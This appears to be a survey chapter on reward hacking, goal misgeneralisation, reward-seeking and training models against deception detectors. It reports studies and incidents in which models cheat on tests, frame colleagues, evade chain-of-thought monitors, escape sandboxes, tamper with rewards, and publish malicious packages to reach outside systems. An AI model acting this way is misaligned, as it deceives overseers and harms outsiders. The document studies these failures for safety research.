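Designers cannot avoid these errors by learning the true reward from people's behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even unlimited data would not determine it. They describe a person by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*).

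Suppose someone keeps losing at chess. They may want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at it, or want nothing and move by fixed habit. Each explanation can predict every move exactly, so watching more games won't show which is true. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. An AI system acting on this evidence can't rule out a reward under which its policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible choice.

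Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, although it usually solves similar problems of inference. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds only a few symbols to a program, so "wants to win, plays badly" and "wants to lose, plays well" are about equally simple. The account with no wants may be simpler than either, because it omits the detail about which mistakes a person makes and how large they are. That part of the argument is informal, since nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable account of human preferences.

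The observer therefore has to assume something about how people's choices relate to what they want. The formula for annotators' choices makes one such assumption, that mistakes are random and are rarer when the difference in quality is larger. If annotators instead consistently favour confident answers, the reward model will score confidence as valuable. Armstrong and Mindermann still see some hope, because people often agree about what others want and where they are irrational. This agreement suggests shared assumptions, which designers could try to identify and build in. But no amount of behavioural data can confirm those assumptions, so a guarantee has to list them.

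### Low training error and high regret

Even with correct assumptions about people, a reward model that is accurate on its training data can lead to a bad policy. The policy's *regret* is the difference between its true reward and that of the best available policy. Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that for any fixed positive average error in the reward model, some data distributions allow high regret. They called this an error–regret mismatch.

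Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give an inequality that shows where the gap comes from:

|average reward error under the new policy| ≤ *C* × √(mean squared error on the training distribution)

The coefficient *C* is the square root of the average squared ratio of a response's new probability to its probability in the training data. It equals 1 if the probabilities have not changed and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that were rare in the data.

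Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model correctly gives every response 0.5 except one. That response is worthless, but the model gives it 1, and the reference model produces it one time in a million. The mean squared error is one in a million, so its square root is 0.001. For a policy that always gives the worthless response, *C* is 1,000. The inequality then allows an average error of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is exactly the error that occurs. The solution to the training objective shows when the policy gets there:

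| β | Share of worthless responses | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015% | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.49 |
| 0.025 | 99.8% | 0.001 |

Halving the penalty once does little damage, but halving it again destroys nearly all the value. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments with the same pattern, in which the true reward rises along with the proxy and then suddenly collapses. A test of the reward model on 10,000 responses from the reference model would have only about a 1% chance of including the worthless response. More generally, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead, because during training the reward model scores the current policy's outputs, which may differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

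### Over-optimisation curves

Researchers can't plot true reward directly, so they use a stand-in. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of human judges, trained proxies on its choices, and measured the gold reward as a policy moved away from its starting point. The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

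gold reward gain = *d* × (*a* − *b* ln *d*), where *d* = √KL

and *a* and *b* depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. On this formula the entire gain disappears at e² times the divergence at which it peaks, or about 7.4 times.

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that the same formula fits them when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward.

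Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one for a simplified model in which true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a divergence of at most *K*, no method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

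where *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The two limits have separate causes. *K* restricts how selective the policy can be, and *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, so for every other response the best guess is the average. If *p* is 1 and *K* is unlimited, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a larger budget risks over-optimisation and a smaller one wastes information.

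In their experiments, a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters judged the responses, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed √ln *M* closely (R² = 0.992). ln *M* fitted almost as well (0.990), but √*M* fitted much worse (0.803). The results are good evidence that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, and weaker evidence for the exact formula. Like the earlier curves, they measure disagreement between two networks, so they will not reveal a flaw that people, the gold model and the proxy all miss.

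### Conditions that do give a bound

The theorems so far rule out guarantees for unlimited optimisation of a fixed proxy, but limited optimisation is easier to bound. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that if designers know a ceiling on the reward error at each distance from the base policy, limiting that distance limits how far the proxy can exceed the true reward. The paper treats finding such a ceiling for a real reward model as a separate empirical problem.

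The reasoning behind Tang and colleagues' inequality gives a version that needs less knowledge:

true gain ≥ proxy gain − √χ² × *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the reward error over the reference model's responses. The quantity χ² is *C*² − 1, with *C* measured from the reference model. The inequality holds whether or not the errors are independent of the true value, and for any tail as long as *s* is finite. For a program that keeps the best of *N* responses, χ² is *N*²/(2*N* − 1) − 1. Applied to the example with normal errors, where *s* is 1, this gives:

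| Responses to choose from | Actual average gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | none |

The guarantee ends at 13 responses, although the actual gain continues to rise. The guarantee has to cover the worst possible pattern of errors with the given standard deviation, and normally distributed errors are far from the worst. Designers could estimate *s* by having experts carefully judge a sample of the reference model's responses. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, the sample would usually miss the largest ones, and the estimate would be too low.

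A bound on average reward also does little to rule out rare disasters. A divergence of only 1 from the reference model can raise a behaviour's frequency from one in a million responses to about 9.5%. Limiting the reward itself is more effective. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy cannot multiply any response's probability by more than e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1. Clipping the scores to a fixed range also removes their heavy tail. But it can introduce a new error, as Kwa and colleagues note, because a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards may receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

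Designers can also use a conservative estimate of the true reward as the proxy. Aouad and colleagues prove that their ceiling is nearly achievable with a proxy that equals the expected true reward given all the data. The average proxy reward then equals the average true reward under every policy that uses only those data, so raising one raises the other by the same amount. In the heavy-tailed example, this proxy would give about 0.8 to a response with a raw score of 2 but only 0.2 to one with a raw score of 20, so the response with the suspiciously high raw score would no longer win. However, to compute this proxy, designers need to know how the errors are distributed, including in the extreme range where they have almost no data.

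Practical methods approximate this caution. Some lower the score wherever data are scarce. Earlier theory cited by Aouad and colleagues shows that a policy trained this way can succeed where one trained on the best-fitting reward fails, provided that the data cover the relevant responses. Other methods combine several reward models, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains theoretically why this reduces reward hacking. Combining models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against every reward that is sufficiently correlated with the proxy. This protects against poor performance on the true reward only if that reward is in the set.

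Designers can also update the proxy as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically refits the reward model during training, giving more weight to comparisons whose responses resemble the policy's current ones, and reports significantly better results on summarisation and chat. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that retraining with new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

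Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated feedback can work in their model. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right targets at the start because they are low and take few resources to increase. Once all four attributes reach 5, the designers should stop. More generally, if people keep choosing the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources, each round improves true value. If the system can also hold everything outside the current proxy constant, a suitable sequence of proxies leads to the best achievable state.

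These results hold only if people know which attributes matter most at each moment and the system moves slowly compared with how often they check it. The system must also not waste resources. Without this assumption, it could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue before anyone reacted, and the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Finally, the system must not interfere with people's ability to change its objective, which the reward itself does not ensure.

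## What a model learns from its reward

Suppose designers did have a reward without errors, one that scored every outcome exactly as they would. It would still leave open what goal the model learns, because the training algorithm only receives scores for what happens in training. Let *R* be the correct reward and *R′* a different one, and suppose that

*R*(τ) = *R′*(τ) for every episode τ that occurs in training

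where an episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. Training on *R* and training on *R′* then make the same adjustments to the weights and produce the same model. If the two rewards disagree about a situation that arises only after release, the scores cannot have settled which of them the model's behaviour will fit. The hackability theorem concerns a proxy that differs from the true reward, but this problem remains even when the two are identical. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a model learns, from a correct reward, a goal that fits the training situations and goes wrong in new ones.

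### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental examples of goal misgeneralisation. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

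The reward was correct throughout, since only the coin earned anything. But going right earned the same reward as going for the coin on every training level, and was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a substitute goal when it depends on simpler features of the agent's observations, or when progress towards it brings more frequent feedback.

They separate this from an ordinary loss of skill. An agent that gets stuck against a wall can do only limited damage, whereas one that keeps its skills and pursues the wrong goal can use them to reach much worse outcomes. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour τ in the new environment. One is that the agent is optimising some reward, and the other is that it follows a fixed policy that optimises nothing. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the true reward is low and, on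 average,

*p*(τ | optimising some reward) > *p*(τ | following a fixed policy)

These probabilities are impractical to compute outside very small environments, so for larger agents any statement of the learned goal is a hypothesis. For example, the CoinRun agent might have learned to head for the tall wall at the end of the level instead of simply going right, and researchers needed further experiments to favour "go right".

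In one maze game, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Following either colour or shape would have earned full reward in training, so the reward did not favour one over the other. Another game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect every one. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

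Misgeneralisation in CoinRun fell sharply when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. An agent that always runs right loses at most 2% of the available reward across this mix of levels, but that loss was enough to change what the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also taught the agent to find them everywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an algorithm that learned to pursue the coin through continued training on the altered levels, without receiving any reward there.

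With the first two remedies, the designers knew which features coincided in training and could separate them. But the developers of a language model have no list of everything that coincides with a good score across millions of tasks. One of those things is approval from whatever assigns the score.

### Reward as a goal

In 2022, Alex Turner argued that a trained model does not optimize for reward. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to a high score, and this does not require the model to represent reward or pursue it. The CoinRun agent, for example, runs to the right without any concept of a score. Some theorems prove that reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the highest reward, but they describe procedures that keep updating an estimate for every possible state until the estimates settle. Training a large network does not do this. Turner also compared the model to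 a person who avoids a drug because they know it would be intensely rewarding, so its reward never shapes them.

One critic replied that people are a poor guide, because their motives do not all come from reward learning. Turner argued that models do not pursue reward as a goal by default, but he did not rule out that some might, so researchers would have to measure whether a particular model does.

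*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader (whatever process scores its outputs) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Two examples from *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) show how this differs from reward hacking. The boat that spins in circles collecting power-ups is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of a grader. A model that considers hard-coding the answers to a test, reasons that the grader would probably catch it, and solves the problem properly is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

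The CoinRun remedy may not work on a model that acts on its predictions of what the grader will reward. Moving the coin makes "go right" lose reward, but a grader also scores any new tasks the designers add. If the model predicts the grader correctly, it does well on all of them, so the new tasks don't train it to behave differently. It does what its developers intend except when the grader is wrong or when it predicts that no grader is present.

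Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would do equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

### One task, two beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They take two copies of the model and fine-tune each on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. For the first copy, these describe a world in which OpenAI's automated code grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. For the second copy, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do ordinary programming tasks, and the researchers calculate

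gap = (rate of comprehensions if the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate of comprehensions if the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions)

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preference and negative if it follows the users'. The method has to make these preferences conflict, because in early trials the documents described only one party's preference and models inferred that the other parties agreed. A shift towards comprehensions could then have been an attempt to please users.

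To check the method, the team trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. They then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while the balance among the other parties changed little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

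The same team also used a test in which the model can complete its task only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. An early version of o3 broke the promise in 40% of runs if it had learned that the grader rewards completing the task, and in 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. Believing that the grader rewards task completion rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well, so its 9% rate is not reassuring.

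These results cover intermediate versions of one model on coding tasks. The documents may also change more than the intended belief. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises, probably because they made honesty more prominent. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports that documents that merely discuss a model's tendency to cheat can raise or lower its cheating. Comparing two matched copies removes the effects that both sets share, but it doesn't account for every difference between the sets.

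*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the trend in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. But Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from another company's model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found that the model's unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training, and that steering its activations away from the representation of a grader lowered the training reward. Overall, there is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that it always does.

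### Why varied training may favour general strategies

The variety of training tasks may partly explain such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

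A simplified calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose a model begins with a narrow trick for each kind of task, which it uses on one attempt in 100, and a habit of working out what the grader wants, which it uses on one in a million. Both always succeed. Each training step multiplies the odds of a successful strategy, relative to failing ones, by e^0.01, or about 1.01, and training lasts 2,000 steps. With only one kind of task, both strategies grow by a factor of e²⁰, and the trick remains 10,000 times as common. With ten kinds, each trick applies on only 200 steps and grows by e², while the general habit applies on all 2,000 and still grows by e²⁰:

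general habit : narrow trick = 10⁻⁴ × e^(20 − 2) ≈ 6,600 : 1

With only two kinds of task, the general habit is already ahead by about 2 to 1. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in its own toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when variety and initial likelihood are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

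The calculation assumes that reward-seeking carries over perfectly from one kind of task to another, and the same calculation applies to every other general strategy. Trying to do what the user intended also works on all ten kinds of task if the graders are sound. Flawed tasks favour reward-seeking over this alternative, and under these assumptions even a modest share of them matters more the longer training lasts. If 10% of the steps use tasks that only cheating can pass, reward-seeking gains an extra factor of e² (about 7) over 2,000 steps and e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) over 20,000.

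Good traits can spread as well. In 2026 OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness during reinforcement learning improved results on several alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a 20-billion-parameter open model but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their synthetic training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

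### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Language models often learn to exploit flaws in their training tasks without being prompted to, as *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found in tests using four environments with built-in loopholes. However, models with a similar ability to cheat can differ in how often they do it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned two open models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. Both found about 35% of the exploits when asked to look for them. Without that request, one cheated in about 25% of cases and the other in fewer than 5%.

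In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks made models misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the experiment and repeat it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. A model first learns about three cheats, either from its prompt or from synthetic documents in its training data. One cheat makes every comparison return "equal", another exits with a success code before the tests run, and the third rewrites the test report to show a pass. The researchers then train the model with reinforcement learning on programming problems where all three cheats work. Afterwards, they test whether it misbehaves outside programming contests, for example by disrupting a monitoring system or framing a colleague.

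Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the cheats but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most training settings. When the models knew about the cheats only from documents, two of the four learned to cheat. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Among the document-trained runs that learned to cheat, the average misalignment score across tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from a single test, in which one model framed a colleague 65% of the time. Cheating cannot account for all of the misalignment, because in two of the four models the documents had already raised it before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect from documents.

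The replication also trained models with a KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its reference model. These models still learned to cheat, but unexpectedly, their chain of thought read as if they were solving the problem properly. They also showed less of the wider misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that does not reason about a cheat may have memorised it. If so, a penalty that limits the spread of misalignment could also make the written reasoning less useful to a monitor.

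Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later, larger test, in which researchers deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 of the company's real training environments that were known to be hackable. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' infrastructure, tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much in the cybersecurity simulations. When there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving, the trained model appeared aligned, as a reward-seeker would.

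The comparison is strong evidence that heavy exposure to hackable tasks can cause severe misbehaviour in a capable model. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training runs, where such tasks are a minority. The evidence is also limited because another language model simulated the results of every action in the comparison.

Developers have several partial remedies. In inoculation prompting, the training instructions permit or invite the cheat, so a model that cheats does not learn to defy its instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalisation. Anthropic found that adding environments designed to teach aligned behaviour can substantially reduce both reward hacking and reward-seeking. When a monitor detects cheating, the method in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues,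 2026) confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which is deleted after training. This prevented even some cheats that the monitor missed, but the team tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

### The 2026 incidents as evidence about training

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

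Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The later assessment calls the model's reasoning biased. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly said it was dealing with real systems in about 1% of its steps.

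Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan. When given stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share of runs in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier.

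The models behaved much like the CoinRun agent. In a sealed test environment, "get the secret" and "get the secret without harming outsiders" earn the same reward, because there are no outsiders to harm. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, so an overly strong drive to complete tasks fits the incidents better than a hidden agenda does. The incidents do not show whether the models' goal was to complete the task or to get a high score, since getting the secret would have achieved both.

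It is also unclear which part of training was responsible. In August, Anthropic hypothesized that flawed training environments had contributed, and the experiment with 80 hackable environments makes this plausible. In September, it reported finding no single root cause for the biased reasoning. The reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it.

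Anthropic has slowed some of its reinforcement learning for safety reasons. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that did not mention one. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated those only after repairs. After the incidents, it paused higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. The company also supports a verifiable, industry-wide arrangement to pace development. It admits that its controls have gaps, since human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings and left flawed environments in use.

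Defenders of current training methods can point to how rarely such incidents occur and to better results from newer models. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents comprising six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no incidents of that severity beyond the four already known. Biased reasoning has also become less common in the company's newer models.

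These figures are good evidence that severe misbehaviour was rare in the situations the models encountered. But those situations seldom combined an open connection, an unsolvable task and mixed signals about what was real, and the rate is much higher when all three are present. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far the 30% applies to real systems, because the newer models acted only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

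## Using inspection as a training signal

A developer with a tool for detecting deception can also use it to train the model, by lowering the reward whenever the tool flags deception. This is most attractive where outputs are hard to judge but the activations reveal the deception. The risk is that the model learns to avoid detection without becoming more honest.

### The detector becomes a proxy

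A detector used this way is a proxy reward. Let *R* be the ordinary reward, *d* the detector's score for deception, and λ the weight of the penalty. Training then maximises

*R* − λ*d*

The score *d* falls if the model stops deceiving, but also if it continues to deceive in a way the detector misses. The penalty does not distinguish between these two changes. Most proxies are used only for training, but developers also need the detector as evidence of whether the model is safe to release.

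In the earlier audit example, 100 of 1,000 models had a flaw, the audit flagged 60 of them, and 4.5% of the models it cleared were flawed. Suppose the developer trains the flagged models until they pass the audit, instead of holding them back. Of the 60 flawed models it flagged, suppose training removes the flaw from 30 and only the sign of it from the rest. All 1,000 models now pass, but 70 are still flawed, and the audit can no longer help find them. The 7% flaw rate is lower than the original 10% but higher than the 4.5% achieved by holding back flagged models. To match 4.5%, training would have to remove the flaw from about 92% of the flagged, flawed models.

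The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz later called the practice "the most forbidden technique". *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) accepts that such training partly selects for hidden misbehaviour, but tentatively argues that it can also produce the desired behaviour and that developers should be more open to it.

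### Penalising stated intentions

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on written reasoning. During reinforcement learning, an automated monitor read the model's chain of thought, and the researchers penalised reasoning that indicated a plan to hack the reward. They measured actual cheating separately and did not use that measurement in training. The reasoning stopped triggering the monitor, but the model could still cheat. The experiment shows that a penalty can remove the sign of a flaw without fixing the flaw itself, though it does not show that this always happens.

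Leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training only on outputs can also hide misbehaviour from a monitor, because a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. The paper offers two mitigations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats monitoring of reasoning as one layer of protection among several in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), and recommends that developers, all else equal, avoid training reasoning to "look nice".

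### When a lie detector produces honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when training with a lie detector makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to evade the detector. They built about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question, and trained a probe on 5% of them. The probe then helped to label the rest. They scored an undetected lie at 2 points, the truth at 1, and a detected lie at −1, to represent labellers who prefer a pleasing lie unless the probe flags it.

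If the detector catches a fraction *t* of lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

which is less than the truth earns once *t* exceeds one third. A model that couldn't affect which of its lies the detector caught would therefore do better by being honest. But when Cundy and Gleave used an algorithm that tries several answers and reinforces the best-scoring ones, models lied more than 85% of the time with detectors that caught fewer than about 70% of lies. The average lie is a poor guide here because training favours the lies that the detector misses.

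With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. A different algorithm, which learns from fixed pairs of answers and does not explore, kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening the KL penalty reduced deception towards zero, partly because the reference model was already fairly honest.

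Cundy and Gleave recommend training with little exploration, a strong KL penalty, and a detector that catches over 90% of lies, along with monitoring that plays no part in labelling. They are unsure whether this would work for much larger models, which may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. Developers of reasoning models also tend to use weaker KL penalties.

### Features as rewards

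Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Checking such statements is expensive because the grader has to search the web. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample of text from a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts. One pair of probes finds factual claims and flags the doubtful ones. Gemma then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and another pair of probes scores the retractions and corrections. The reward combines those scores with ratings of readability and relevance. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini.

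The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections as the model wrote, which made the text that followed more accurate, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. With the same monitoring and insertions, the original model achieved roughly half of the total reduction. The model made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so the improvement did not come from saying less.

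During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore raise its score only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations. As with any proxy, it could still learn to write text that the probes scored too highly.

The evidence that the detector stayed accurate is incomplete. Before training, the probe that classifies claims had an AUC of 0.94. Afterwards, on the trained model's activations, 85–88% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56–61% of all false claims. These are different measures, and the later test relied on another probe to find the claims, so the figures do not show how much accuracy changed. A more direct comparison exists for the reward probes, which did equally well at choosing the best of 32 candidate repairs with activations from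 the original model and from the trained one.

Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, concludes that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations. The results fit that conclusion, but the comparison of reward probes used a single run, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation might change the outcome. Gemini provided both the training labels and the final grades, so only the team's manual checks could reveal a consistent error by Gemini.

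*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) explains why this separation matters. Byrnes thinks training ordinary language models against their own internals is almost certainly a bad idea, but he sees more hope for a system in which the reward cannot directly alter the part the tool reads. In human compassion, for example, believing that a friend is suffering triggers an innate reaction, but the reaction does not directly rewrite the belief. Goodfire's frozen copy achieves a similar separation during training. Byrnes adds that even then, if an undetected deception arises by chance, the reward will reinforce it.

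*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests a design without this separation. The probe reads the activations of the model being trained, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights directly to lower the probe's score. When the probe stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero but the models still complied with harmful requests. When the researchers updated the probe after each change to the model, harmful compliance fell substantially. In a separate experiment on lying under pressure, training with updated probes raised the honesty score of Qwen3-14B, an open model, from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75.

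The models trained against harmfulness rarely refused outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and others often produced broken text. The probe penalised signs of harm but did not specify what a good answer looks like.

Because the model trains against each updated probe, it might also eventually represent harm in a way that no linear probe can read. This did not happen in the experiment. After training, new probes trained from scratch had an AUC of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88–0.89 before, and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99 before. This shows that the models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text. It is weaker evidence that a probe would catch the misconduct that remains in the models' own answers, because the test used labelled texts from the same collections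 as the probes' training examples. Fitting a new probe also requires labelled examples, which developers do not have for a flaw they have not noticed.

### Keeping some tools out of training

A common precaution is to use some tools during training and reserve others for checking the trained model. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* suggests training with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and using slower ones, such as activation oracles and AI agents, for the final test. Goodfire admits that the tools rely on some of the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the final test can be.

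In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) measured what happens to probes not used in training. They trained Gemma 3 1B to prefer the less toxic of several candidate answers and compared different ways of judging toxicity.

| Judge used in training | Toxic answers afterwards | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of probes retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
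| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| A classifier that reads only the text | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |

The original model gave toxic answers 23% of the time. Unexpectedly, the probes did worst after training with the text classifier, even though that training never used the activations. Keeping a tool out of training therefore doesn't ensure it stays accurate, so developers need to test it again afterwards. These results come from one noisy run of a small model, so they are weak evidence that training on probes preserves detection better in general.

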